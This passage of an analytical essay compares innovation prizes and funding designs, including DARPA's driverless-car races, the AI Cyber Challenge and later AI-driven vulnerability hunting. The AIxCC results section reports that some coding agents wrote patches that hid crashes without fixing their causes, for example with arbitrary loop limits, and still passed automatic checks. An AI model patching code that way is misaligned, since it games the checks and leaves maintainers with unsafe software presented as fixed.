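A government that needs a replacement for silver paint cares whether it gets one, but the study doesn't measure whether the Air Force got its coating. It records whether the winning firm later won any defence contract outside the programme, whatever the contract was for. Howell and colleagues argue that technology from the programme can enter military use only through such a contract, so a programme that doesn't produce any isn't helping the military. That is a strong argument against specified topics on average. But the research can't have contributed much to some of the contracts that count in favour of open topics. The rocket firm Aevum won a $50,000 open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million launch contract that September, before a three-month research study could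 have finished. The award itself may still have helped Aevum win the launch contract.

Comparing winners with losers also misses any effect a topic has on the losers. Specified topics drew about 13 proposals each. If all 13 firms started work on conductive coatings because the Air Force asked for them, and carried on whether or not they won, the topic would have steered 13 firms, but the measured effect would be zero because winners and losers would look the same afterwards. There is no evidence that this happened, and probably few losing firms carried on without the money. Still, the two results don't contradict each other, because the farm society study estimates the effect of announcing a topic and the Air Force study estimates the effect of winning.

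Venture funding is an even less direct measure of what a government wants. Investors fund firms they expect to profit from, and that profit may have little to do with benefits to the public. The study also can't show whether the money was new or would otherwise have gone to another start-up. Venture funding also favours technology with a large commercial market. A coating that only the Air Force needs, or a safety tool with few buyers, could work perfectly and never interest a venture investor. Anduril, a weapons company that won an open award in 2019 and at least $756 million in defence contracts by 2023, already had venture investors and a product to sell. Its success fits the programme's aim of bringing new firms into defence, but it is little evidence of whether an open call can produce something for which there is no market.

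Sponsors have combined set and open topics. Congress now requires every part of the Defense Department that runs the small-business programme to offer at least one open topic a year, and the Air Force planned to spend 80 percent of its programme budget on open topics and 20 percent on set ones. The farm society let its judges reward inventions that nobody had asked for. It announced 205 silver medals and awarded 498, so most went to machines that weren't on the schedule. China's computing list also has an open category, but only for mature technology.

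The farm society still named a machine when it knew what British farmers lacked. American harvesters were far ahead of British ones, and in 1876 a representative of the Society saw McCormick machines in Philadelphia that bound the cut corn automatically. The Society offered a gold medal for a sheaf binder at its 1877 show. After a field trial the judges decided that none of the machines, including McCormick's, worked well enough, and withheld the medal. They awarded it the next year to an improved McCormick machine. McCormick was building binders before the Society asked for one, so the medal did not prompt the invention. But the Society gave McCormick a reason to make the machine work in English fields by naming it and testing it there.

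## DARPA's driverless vehicle races

DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, ran its races for driverless vehicles much as the farm society ran its sheaf-binder contest. In March 2004 it offered $1 million for crossing 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. No vehicle got past 7.5 miles, so DARPA did not award the prize. Nineteen months later five vehicles finished a similar course, and in 2007 six drove themselves through the streets of a disused air base. Some of the engineers then went to Google and started the project that became Waymo, whose driverless taxis now give more than half a million rides a week. The races are one of the strongest examples in favor of prizes, though much of what happened before and after them had other causes.

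### The prize law and the one-third goal

DARPA (2006) describes the power Congress gave the Defense Department to award cash prizes. DARPA could give away up to $10 million a year through open, widely advertised competitions. Any contest worth more than $1 million needed approval from a senior Pentagon official, so the $1 million prize in 2004 was the largest DARPA could offer on its own authority. The power was due to expire in September 2007, but Congress renewed it, and DARPA has since used it for contests such as the AI Cyber Challenge.

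DARPA chose driverless vehicles because the defence authorisation act for 2001 had set a goal that a third of the military's operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015.

DARPA underestimated how hard the race would be. In 2003 Colonel Negron, who was running it, told the military communications association AFCEA that the route would cover about 300 miles from Los Angeles to Las Vegas and that a team could win at the first attempt. The organisers later halved the distance, and the best vehicle still covered only 5 percent of the shortened route. The mistake cost DARPA little because it owed nothing until a team finished, but the teams had to absorb their own losses.

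### Three races

| Race | Course | Prize money | Vehicles at the start | Finishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert in ten hours | $1 million | 15 | None |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert in ten hours | $2 million | 23 | Five, four of them within the limit |
| November 2007 | About 60 miles of streets with traffic, in six hours | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 | 11 | Six |

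The desert races had an unusually good acceptance test. Two hours before the start in 2005, each team received a computer file with 2,935 points along the route, roughly one every 70 metres, and the width and speed limit of each stretch. DARPA had kept the area closed to teams since July, so nobody could practise on the course. Once a vehicle set off, its team could not touch it, and a crew followed with a switch that could stop it in an emergency. The vehicle had to reach the end to pass, so a team could gain nothing by arguing over definitions, as a Chinese firm might over "30 days of stable training".

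However, the vehicles only had to find the road and avoid stationary obstacles at speed. The file gave them the route, and they didn't have to deal with moving traffic because officials paused a slow vehicle whenever a faster one needed to pass.

DARPA put a lot of work into deciding who could race. For the 2005 race it received 195 applications, up from 106 the year before, and watched 136 videos of vehicles in action. Its staff then visited 118 teams and watched each vehicle drive a 200-metre course three times. They invited 43 teams to eight days of trials at a California speedway and chose 23 of them for the desert race.

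Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of one of Carnegie Mellon University's two vehicles. The Gray Team, run by people from an insurance company in Louisiana, finished fourth. TerraMax, a large truck from the manufacturer Oshkosh, finished fifth. Officials stopped it at sunset to protect the crew following it, left it in the desert overnight with its engine running and let it finish the next day.

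The 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, took place at a former air base in Victorville, California. Vehicles had to obey traffic law, take turns at four-way stops, merge, park and reroute around blocked roads. They shared the streets with human drivers and other robots, but no pedestrians. Carnegie Mellon's car, built with General Motors, finished about 20 minutes faster than Stanford's, and Virginia Tech came third. The cars from MIT and Cornell collided at low speed, but both finished.

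### What changed between 2004 and 2005

Before both desert races, DARPA told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically complete the whole course, so the difficulty was mostly in the software. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes how the Stanford team dealt with it.

Stanley was a Volkswagen Touareg with five laser range finders on its roof, which pointed forwards and down at slightly different angles. As the car moved, the lasers swept the ground ahead and the software compared the heights of neighbouring points. If two differed by more than 15 cm, the software marked an obstacle.

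This rule worked badly on a bouncing car. The lasers hit the ground up to 30 metres away. If the software's estimate of the car's tilt is wrong by half a degree, a point at that distance appears about 26 cm too high or too low, and flat ground looks like a wall. In the team's data, the software marked 12.6 percent of drivable ground as an obstacle, and one such error could send the car off the road. Instruments accurate enough to prevent this cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

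The team noticed that the error grew with the time between two measurements, because the tilt estimate drifted. They switched to a probabilistic rule that allowed for more drift between points measured further apart in time. The software then marked an obstacle only when drift was unlikely to explain the difference in height.

The team also stopped setting the thresholds by hand. A person drove the car over clear ground, and the software treated the strip it had driven over as safe and a strip on either side as obstacles, then adjusted the thresholds to match. Together, these changes cut false obstacles from 12.6 percent of drivable ground to 0.002 percent. The share of off-road ground marked as obstacles fell only slightly, from 22.6 to 22.0 percent, so the improvement didn't come from making the software less sensitive.

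Stanley's lasers could reliably detect obstacles about 22 metres away, which was enough for 25 miles per hour, but the team estimated from the 2004 course that the car would need to reach 35. A camera could see further, but a road's colour changes with the surface, the light and the dust on the lens. So the software learned the colours of the ground that the lasers had just found to be safe and looked for the same colours up to 70 metres ahead. It kept relearning them and could adapt from pavement to grass in under a second. The team used the camera only to control speed. If it found no clear road within 40 metres, Stanley slowed to 25 miles per hour, the speed the lasers could support, so a camera error would usually only slow the car down.

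Carnegie Mellon did almost as well with a different emphasis. Its staff spent the two hours before the start planning the route in great detail. Much of the improvement on 2004 clearly came from better software, but not from any single method.

The most useful component to come out of the 2005 race was a rotating unit of 64 lasers that scanned all the way round the vehicle. It belonged to Team DAD, from Morgan Hill in California, which covered 26 miles and came twelfth. The team's founders owned Velodyne, a loudspeaker maker, which began selling the unit to others. Five of the six finishers in 2007 carried one. A comparison of winners with losers, like the Air Force study, would have missed this contribution from a losing team.

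DARPA's rules helped ideas spread between teams. Each 2005 semi-finalist had to submit a technical paper on its vehicle, and DARPA published all the papers.

### Who paid

The 2005 race cost DARPA about $7.8 million to run, nearly four times the prize. This paid for contractors, site visits, surveys of the desert's wildlife, radio towers and 30 pickup trucks to follow the vehicles. A sponsor that budgets only for the prize will badly underestimate the cost of testing entries properly.

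The prize was a poor financial bet for the entrants. Split equally among the 195 applicants, the $2 million would have been about $10,000 each. Stanford's team alone had around 50 people, and the 43 semi-finalists had more than 1,000 between them. DARPA's accounts cover only its own spending, but if 1,000 team members each gave three months' work worth $5,000 a month, their labour would have been worth $15 million, not counting vehicles and lasers. Teams couldn't charge their expenses to a government contract, so universities, sponsors and team members bore the cost.

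Companies had their own reasons to help. Volkswagen, Intel and the drinks company Red Bull supported Stanford, and General Motors supported Carnegie Mellon. In the entry model's terms, the private value of success, b, was far larger than the prize, as it probably was for the Ansari X Prize. But a large b is less reason here to think that teams would have gone ahead anyway, because DARPA created much of it. There was little demand for a car that could cross a desert by itself until DARPA turned the task into a televised race.

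For the 2007 race, DARPA added advance funding to the prizes. It paid 11 teams, including Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, up to $1 million each in advance and offered $3.5 million in prizes. The most impressive result of the series therefore came from a mix of the two, with more of the money paid in advance.

### From the races to Waymo

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009, a little over a year after the Urban Challenge, and put Sebastian Thrun, the leader of Stanford's team, in charge. It also hired Chris Urmson, who had been technical director of Carnegie Mellon's winning team and later ran the project. *The Stanford Entry in the Urban Challenge* (Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues, 2008) lists several more of the project's early engineers as authors, including Dmitri Dolgov, who became Waymo's co-chief executive in 2021. Anthony Levandowski is also listed. His driverless motorcycle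 had reached the 2005 trials as the entry from Berkeley's Blue Team.

They took some of the methods with them. Google's cars, like Stanley, combined lasers, radar and cameras and used probabilities to handle uncertainty. Stanley had also kept its steering wheel and pedals so that engineers could test the software on ordinary journeys with someone ready to take over, and Google tested its cars that way for years.

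Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023. In September 2026 it gave 1.53 million rides in California, its most there in any month so far, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its cars drove nearly half of their miles in the state without a passenger.

The cars crash less often than people do. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo estimates that its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had. The best independent check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by IIHS, a research body funded by US insurers. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and scrapes too minor to report to the police, which left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million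 miles between 2021 and 2024. Human drivers in the same places would have had about 200. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

After those years, in November 2025, Waymo began taking passengers onto freeways in California, and a year later freeways have become its main difficulty. On 5 November 2026 three of its cars drove into a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways as an "imminent hazard". Nobody was hurt, but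 similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions, and Waymo's fixes hadn't worked.

Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all five of the areas that had them, out of the 13 it serves (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars still run on city streets. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, pointed out that remote staff help the cars when they run into trouble (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). DARPA's 2005 rules banned such help, so some of Waymo's trips wouldn't have counted as finishes.

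### How much the races caused

DARPA credits its races with considerable influence, but its own statements are not independent evidence. In a ten-year retrospective, DARPA (2014) quoted one of its officers, Scott Wadle, who called the fresh thinking at the 2004 race "the spark" for later advances in driverless vehicles. In 2006, the year before its power to award prizes was due to expire, DARPA also told Congress that graduate school applicants were citing the races.

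Research on driverless land vehicles was about twenty years old when the races began, and DARPA had been funding it since the 1980s. That decade Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the German armed forces' university in Munich, got a van to drive itself along empty motorway. In 1995 his team's Mercedes drove from Munich to Denmark with little human help, reaching 175 km/h. The same year two Carnegie Mellon researchers, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, crossed the United States in a van that steered itself for 98 percent of the way. Thrun and colleagues credit Pomerleau and Dickmanns with earlier work on finding roads. Thrun's team used a human driver to label the ground, a method similar to Pomerleau's.

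But all those vehicles had a person at the wheel who could correct mistakes. A vehicle that needs help every 50 miles is a good research result, but it would have lost the 2005 race. The prize made teams work on reliability and on making the parts work together, which academics have less reason to do because it rarely makes a good paper.

The races also drew new people to driverless vehicles, as a government trying to steer technology would want. Stanford formed its team in July 2004, a month after DARPA formally announced the second race, and 160 of the 195 applicants for 2005 were new. This is stronger evidence of such movement than Brunt and colleagues found at the farm society. It still doesn't cleanly measure how much work the races added, because nobody recorded what the newcomers would have done otherwise. Carnegie Mellon, which won in 2007, had worked on driverless vehicles for two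 decades and would surely have continued on grants.

Later development depended much more on private money. Google's project took 11 years to open a public service. Waymo raised $5.6 billion in one funding round in 2024, more than 500 times what the 2005 race cost DARPA. General Motors spent over $10 billion on a competitor, Cruise, and gave up on its robotaxis in December 2024. From about 2012, large neural networks also took over the task of recognising what the sensors detect, an advance that did not come from the races. Companies spent these sums because a working robotaxi could earn a great deal, and that would have been true without DARPA.

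The driverless car industry most likely started earlier because of the races. In 2009 Google could hire people who had already worked together on cars that drove in traffic, and it had seen proof that such cars were possible. Without the races it would have had to recruit such a group from scattered laboratories, or wait for someone else to show that the idea worked. That could easily have taken several years, but the delay can't be calculated without a comparison group.

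The military goal is a much clearer failure. Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says* reported that Heidi Shyu, the Army's acquisition chief, said the Army would fall far short of the one-third target for 2015 because it had proved too expensive and technically difficult. The Army did find unmanned vehicles useful for jobs such as dealing with roadside bombs.

Two features of the races help to explain this. DARPA acknowledged in 2006 that military vehicles would have to work close to soldiers in places like cities, which the desert race didn't test. The winners also had no customer. DARPA's rules for 2004 offered "no government contract or other incentive" beyond the prize, so they left out the follow-on contract that Che and colleagues recommend. In January 2006 Oshkosh did show the Army a supply truck that used its race technology, but in 2009 the Defense Department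 cancelled the vehicles in Future Combat Systems, the large Army programme that was meant to buy many of the unmanned ones. The engineers went to Google, where they had a buyer.

### The Robotics Challenge

DARPA tried to repeat the success of its vehicle races with a contest for disaster robots. It launched the Robotics Challenge in 2012, a year after the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, where radiation kept workers away from equipment they needed. A robot had to drive a car, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, cross rubble, climb stairs and complete a surprise task. DARPA again combined push and pull by giving some teams research money and robots and offering $3.5 million in prizes. KAIST, a South Korean university, won the final in June 2015 with a robot that finished all eight tasks in under 45 minutes. Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering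 Center came third. Many robots fell over, and only three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks, even though people could guide the robots over a poor radio link.

In late 2013 Google also bought two companies involved in this contest, the Japanese firm Schaft, which won the trials, and Boston Dynamics, which had built the robots that DARPA lent to teams. But few customers would pay for a machine that took most of an hour to do jobs a person could do in minutes. A driverless taxi company could start in one sunny suburb and grow from there, while a disaster robot has to work the first time, in a place nobody has prepared, and might then go unused for years. Google's parent company, Alphabet, sold Boston Dynamics in 2017 and closed Schaft in 2018, but kept funding Waymo.

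## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Almost every organisation needs safer software, whereas few customers wanted a disaster robot. In August 2023 DARPA launched the AI Cyber Challenge, or AIxCC, a two-year contest to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. It partnered with ARPA-H, a US agency that funds health research. Entrants worked on open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. Banks, utilities and hospitals depend on it, though volunteers maintain much of it.

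AIxCC is the closest example so far of a government contest directing AI work toward a protective goal, and the winning systems worked well. But by late 2026, AI companies and security firms were finding far more software flaws with no prize on offer, so it is hard to say how much the contest changed.

DARPA had run a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016, in which machines worked on simplified programs in a special operating system. AIxCC used real software and encouraged teams to build on large language models, which weren't available to the earlier entrants.

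### Prizes, credits and the semifinal

The prizes totaled $29.5 million, according to DARPA. Seven small businesses received $1 million each in advance, the seven semifinal winners received $2 million each, and the top three teams in the final shared $8.5 million. The advance payments, about a quarter of the total, were push funding, and the semifinal prizes in effect paid for another year's work. Any team that accepted a prize had to release its system as open source.

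Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits for the final, or $50,000 per finalist, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the fullest study of the contest, reports that each team could spend up to $50,000 on language models and $85,000 on Microsoft's cloud in the scored round. Its lead authors worked with the winning team and others worked for the organiser, so they had an interest in the result, but they also had the scoring database and the code of all seven finalists.

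Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. The organisers had planted about 60 flaws, and the teams' systems found 22 of them and patched 15. The systems also found one real bug in SQLite, a widely used database program.

The round exposed a mistake in the rules. A team could score for a patch only if its own system had first proved that the flaw existed, which penalised systems that were good at fixing flaws but poor at finding them. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against every team's proofs.

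### The final and its scoring

The final ran for about 143 hours. Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second, explains that the rules banned human intervention. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, the systems had no internet access apart from approved language models and the resources needed to build them. Teams had three unscored rounds before the scored one to find faults in their systems.

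The scored challenges came from 24 real projects, including the network analyser Wireshark. Some required a system to search an entire project, while others required it to check a recent change to the code. The organisers planted 63 flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. They wrote most of them by hand, modelled on old bugs, so that a language model couldn't recall the answers from its training data.

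| What a system could submit | Points |
|---|---|
| A proof: an input that makes the program crash or misbehave | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether another tool's warning is real | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle that links findings about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

These weights reflected how much work each item saved a developer. A patch earned three times as many points as a proof because it solved the problem, and a wrong bundle lost points because it misled the developer. Submissions lost up to half their value as the deadline approached.

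The organisers also reduced a team's score on each challenge if some of its submissions there were wrong. The reductions that Zhang and colleagues report fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of submissions that were correct. A system that was right 90 percent of the time lost almost nothing, and one that was right half the time lost about 6 percent of its score. The mild penalty encouraged teams to attempt difficult flaws. But a volunteer maintainer would probably soon stop reading the reports if half of them were wrong.

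### How the systems combined language models with older tools

All seven systems relied on fuzzing, a method decades older than language models. A fuzzer runs a program repeatedly on slightly altered inputs, keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code and records those that cause a crash. It needs a harness, which is test code that feeds each input to one part of the program, and a sanitizer, which stops the program when it does something forbidden, such as writing outside its own memory. The contest took its projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software, so the harnesses already existed.

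Fuzzers work poorly when a program accepts only inputs with an exact structure. If a fuzzer changes a few random bytes in a spreadsheet file, the program will often reject the file before running the flawed code. A language model can read the code, work out the format and write a script that produces valid files for the fuzzer to alter. Six teams used models this way. Five also built agents that read the code, tried to write inputs that trigger a flaw, and passed the ones that nearly worked to the fuzzer.

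To patch a bug, a model read the crash report, searched the project's code and wrote a fix. Ordinary tools then rebuilt the program and reran the crashing input, and most systems also ran the project's own tests. If a check failed, the system sent the error back to the model for another attempt.

The teams combined these parts differently. Team Atlanta, the winner, ran eight patching agents of different designs and stopped when one produced a valid patch. Trail of Bits divided the work into small steps so it could use mid-priced models. Fuzzing Brain, one of the smallest teams, had AI write over 90 percent of its code.

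### Results

| Team | Score | Prize in the final |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta (Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities) | 392.8 | $4 million |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $3 million |
| Theori | 210.7 | $1.5 million |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | None |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | None |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | None |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | None |

Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Some accounts give lower success rates because DARPA first put the number of planted flaws at 70. DARPA also reported that the systems found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and patched 11 of them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 such flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched.

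According to DARPA's page, systems found 37 percent of the planted flaws and patched 25 percent in the semifinal, and found 86 percent and patched 68 percent in the final. The 68 percent is a share of all the planted flaws, although the page describes it as a share of the flaws that systems found. Of the flaws they found, systems patched 68 percent in the semifinal and 80 percent in the final, so most of the improvement was in finding flaws.

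#### What a success cost

DARPA puts the average cost at $152 per successful task, which Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) describes as far below the cost of human labour. The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and models, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. At $152 each, that would mean about 2,360 successes. But the points the teams earned correspond to at most about 700 scoring submissions, so DARPA's count of successes probably includes duplicates. One team, Lacrosse, submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

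A more useful figure is the cost per distinct flaw that at least one system patched. By DARPA's counts, the teams patched 43 planted flaws and 11 real ones, which works out to about $6,600 each. This overstates what a single user would pay, because seven teams were searching the same code, but it excludes the cost of the engineers who built the systems. The figure is well within the range of bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which DARPA says run from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

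#### Reliability mattered more than clever methods

The scores mostly reflect which systems kept running. Wireshark took up about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which probably crippled the systems of Trail of Bits and Theori, and both scored little afterward. Lacrosse's system ran out of memory early on and never recovered. Theori also lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions, which dropped it from second place to third and cost it $1.5 million.

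Zhang and colleagues tested how well simple tools would have done. Ordinary fuzzing, with no language model, found 34 of the 63 planted flaws: 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. They then gave two basic coding agents the crashing input for each flaw, and together the agents correctly patched 36. The researchers conclude that a system that used only these methods and ran reliably would have finished in the top three.

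The language models still made a clear difference. The contest systems found 22 planted flaws that ordinary fuzzing missed, 14 of them in Java. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system was checking a recent change to the code, which narrowed the search.

The weakest part was judging whether a patch was correct. Two experts reviewed the basic agents' patches and rejected 38 percent of one agent's and 46 percent of the other's, although every patch had passed the automatic checks. Some agents had hidden the crash without fixing its cause, for example by putting an arbitrary limit on a loop that should have ended by itself. One patch stopped the crash but made an image library draw the wrong colours at the edges. About 80 percent of the best contest systems' patches were correct. Fuzzing Brain got only 23 percent of its patches right but still came fourth, partly because the accuracy penalty was mild.

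### How much compute and effort the contest moved

The contest drew very little spending on compute. The seven finalists together spent 38 percent of the $945,000 available to them in the scored round. They spent $82,000 on language models, less than a quarter of what the rules allowed, and no team used up either budget. A year later OpenAI spent $1.2 million, at its own prices, on a single search for flaws in Linux, almost 15 times what all the finalists spent on models.

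The prize fund paid for far more labour than compute. At $200,000 a year per engineer, $29.5 million would pay for nearly 150 years of work, and winning teams had good reason to put in more than the prize covered. But some of the competitors were already in the field. Shellphish, for example, had come third in the 2016 contest.

The teams' progress is also difficult to separate from the models' progress. The share of flaws found more than doubled between the semifinal and the final, but in that year the models improved, the teams had more time and money, and the organisers changed the rules and the software. The flaws may also have become easier to find. Fuzzing without a language model found 54 percent of the final's flaws in the later tests, a higher share than all 42 teams achieved in the semifinal. If DARPA had entered the same simple system in both rounds, as Zhang and colleagues suggest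 for future contests, it could have measured how much of the gain came from the teams.

AI companies were interested in this problem before the prizes could have influenced them. The month DARPA launched the contest, Google announced that it was using language models to write test code for OSS-Fuzz. An AI company that finds flaws gains customers for its models and can answer critics who worry that attackers will use those models. In the entry model, b was large and growing for such firms. A university team or a small security firm has much less to gain from the result itself, so the prizes are more likely to have changed their behavior.

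There is one good example of the contest influencing a large company. In November 2024, Google's researchers said that a flaw Team Atlanta found in SQLite during the semifinal had inspired them to try their own AI agent on the same program, where it found a more serious flaw. The contest helped Google choose a target for work it was already doing.

DARPA credits the contest with much more. Nextgov reported that Kathleen Fisher, who ran the office responsible for it, said it had "fundamentally changed our understanding of what is possible". The final gave defenders early public proof that a machine could find and repair a flaw in real software without help, but by then anyone could have tried this with the same models.

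### What happened to the open-sourced systems

Four teams released their systems on the day of the award ceremony, and the others followed. Anyone can now study or reuse the code, unlike that of most commercial security tools. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million for teams that integrated their technology into software used in critical infrastructure. That is less than 5 percent of the prize fund, so the contest spent far more on building the systems than on getting people to use them.

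Zhang and colleagues found serious barriers to using the systems. The teams had designed them for clusters of cloud machines and budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, while most open-source maintainers need something cheap that runs on one computer. Trail of Bits released a version of its system that runs on a laptop, and researchers at Georgia Tech started OSS-CRS, a project to let the systems run through a common interface. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public count of projects using any of the seven systems and no evidence of wide adoption.

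The released systems also depend on commercial models. About 94 percent of the finalists' spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. The contest gave teams little reason to adapt models with public weights, because writing good instructions for a commercial model gave better results with less risk. Only one team used an adapted open model in the final, so the most important component of the other open-source systems is proprietary.

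Better models have also made some of the engineering less valuable. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, in which a program breaks its own rules without crashing. The simplest methods worked best. Fuzzers usually miss such bugs, whereas the contest's scoring depended largely on inputs that caused crashes, so elaborate systems may still be useful for the flaws AIxCC targeted. Even so, the result suggests that a team starting now would build something much simpler.

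### What others did without a prize

#### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, went well beyond the contest's goal. A fuzzer can find flaws but can't show that none are left, whereas formal verification can, because it produces a computer-checked mathematical proof about the program. This method has usually been too expensive for ordinary software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

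The researchers took tests for 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a software collection that AIxCC had also drawn on. They turned each test into a mathematical statement that, for any input up to a certain size, the program finishes without a crash or memory error. Anthropic's model Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proofs, and a proof checker called Rocq verified them. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology news site OpenNET. One was a memory flaw in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

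EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of the proofs. The proofs cover only 239 tests, inputs under 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of one type of computer. Code that no test reaches could still be unsafe, and a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. But the proofs cover every input within those limits, which is a far stronger guarantee than anything AIxCC asked for.

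This project also supports one lesson from the contest, that it helps to pair a language model with a tool that catches its mistakes. The pairing worked better here because the proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, while the contest's automatic checks could pass a bad patch.

#### The PHP flaws

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security researchers had found the flaws in audits with OpenAI and Google models. According to OpenAI, as cited in EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (2026), a firm called Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find one of them. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* says researchers took two weeks to turn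 a two-year-old bug, which had stumped human developers, into working attacks.

Word of the flaws leaked early, and organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Attackers used the flaws, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that no mass attack had followed by late October. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The audits probably prevented harm, but how much depends on whether attackers with the same models would have found the flaws soon afterwards.

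The German government's Sovereign Tech Fund had already used push funding to pay for an audit of PHP's code by the security firm Quarkslab, according to the auditors, Bossuat, Loayza Meneses and colleagues. They found 27 issues, 17 with security implications, but the budget covered only the most critical parts of the code (The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025)). The flaws of 2026 may have been outside those parts. Cheap models ease this budget constraint. The security firm Searchlight Cyber gave GPT-5.6 Sol the code of WordPress, the website software, and in about ten hours the model found a way for an outsider to take over a site. The search cost about $25, according to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*.

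#### Linux, and the shortage of fixes

The largest private effort was the Linux search. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one run of its system had confirmed 948 flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a Linux machine, and had written patches for them (OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*). The cost was about $1,270 per flaw. Much like the AIxCC entries, the system used agents in stages to find flaws, test them and write patches. Some of this design may come from the contest, since the entries' code was public and OpenAI had supported the teams, but it is also an obvious way to divide the work.

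None of these projects needed a state prize, so AI companies would probably have taken up the search for software flaws by 2026 without AIxCC. The contest probably made complete, public systems available a year or so sooner, and trained people to build them. It contributed little to the later surge, which depended on stronger models that the companies built for many other reasons.

The market has been worse at supplying fixes that maintainers can trust. In a pilot with six open-source projects, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). AIxCC was right to give patches more points than proofs, and a contest on the same problem today could do more by paying for fixes that maintainers accept. In 2025, DARPA's organisers decided which patches counted, mostly for flaws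 they had planted themselves, so no maintainer had to decide whether to put one into software that people use.

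## Purchase promises for vaccines and carbon removal

Unlike DARPA's prizes for patches, an advance market commitment (AMC) pays only when a customer takes the product, so a firm has to make something people will use, and enough of it. The first AMC was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes severe pneumonia and was killing more than 700,000 children under five a year when donors pledged the money in 2007. Poor countries got the vaccine unusually quickly, but the promise did little for research. The US government's orders for Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 borrowed from the design, as did Frontier, a fund that pays companies to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

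### Why firms want the promise before they build

A vaccine maker has to pay for research and a factory before it can sell anything. Suppose the factory costs $1 for every dose it will make, and each dose costs another $2 to produce. The firm needs $3 a dose to cover both costs. Once the factory is built, though, the firm is better off selling at $2.10 than not selling, and an aid agency with a fixed budget has good reason to push the price down that far. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and a firm that expects it will build a small factory or none.

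Under an advance market commitment (AMC), donors set aside the top-up money before the firm invests. The price cap still applies after that money runs out, so that countries don't come to rely on a vaccine they can't afford.

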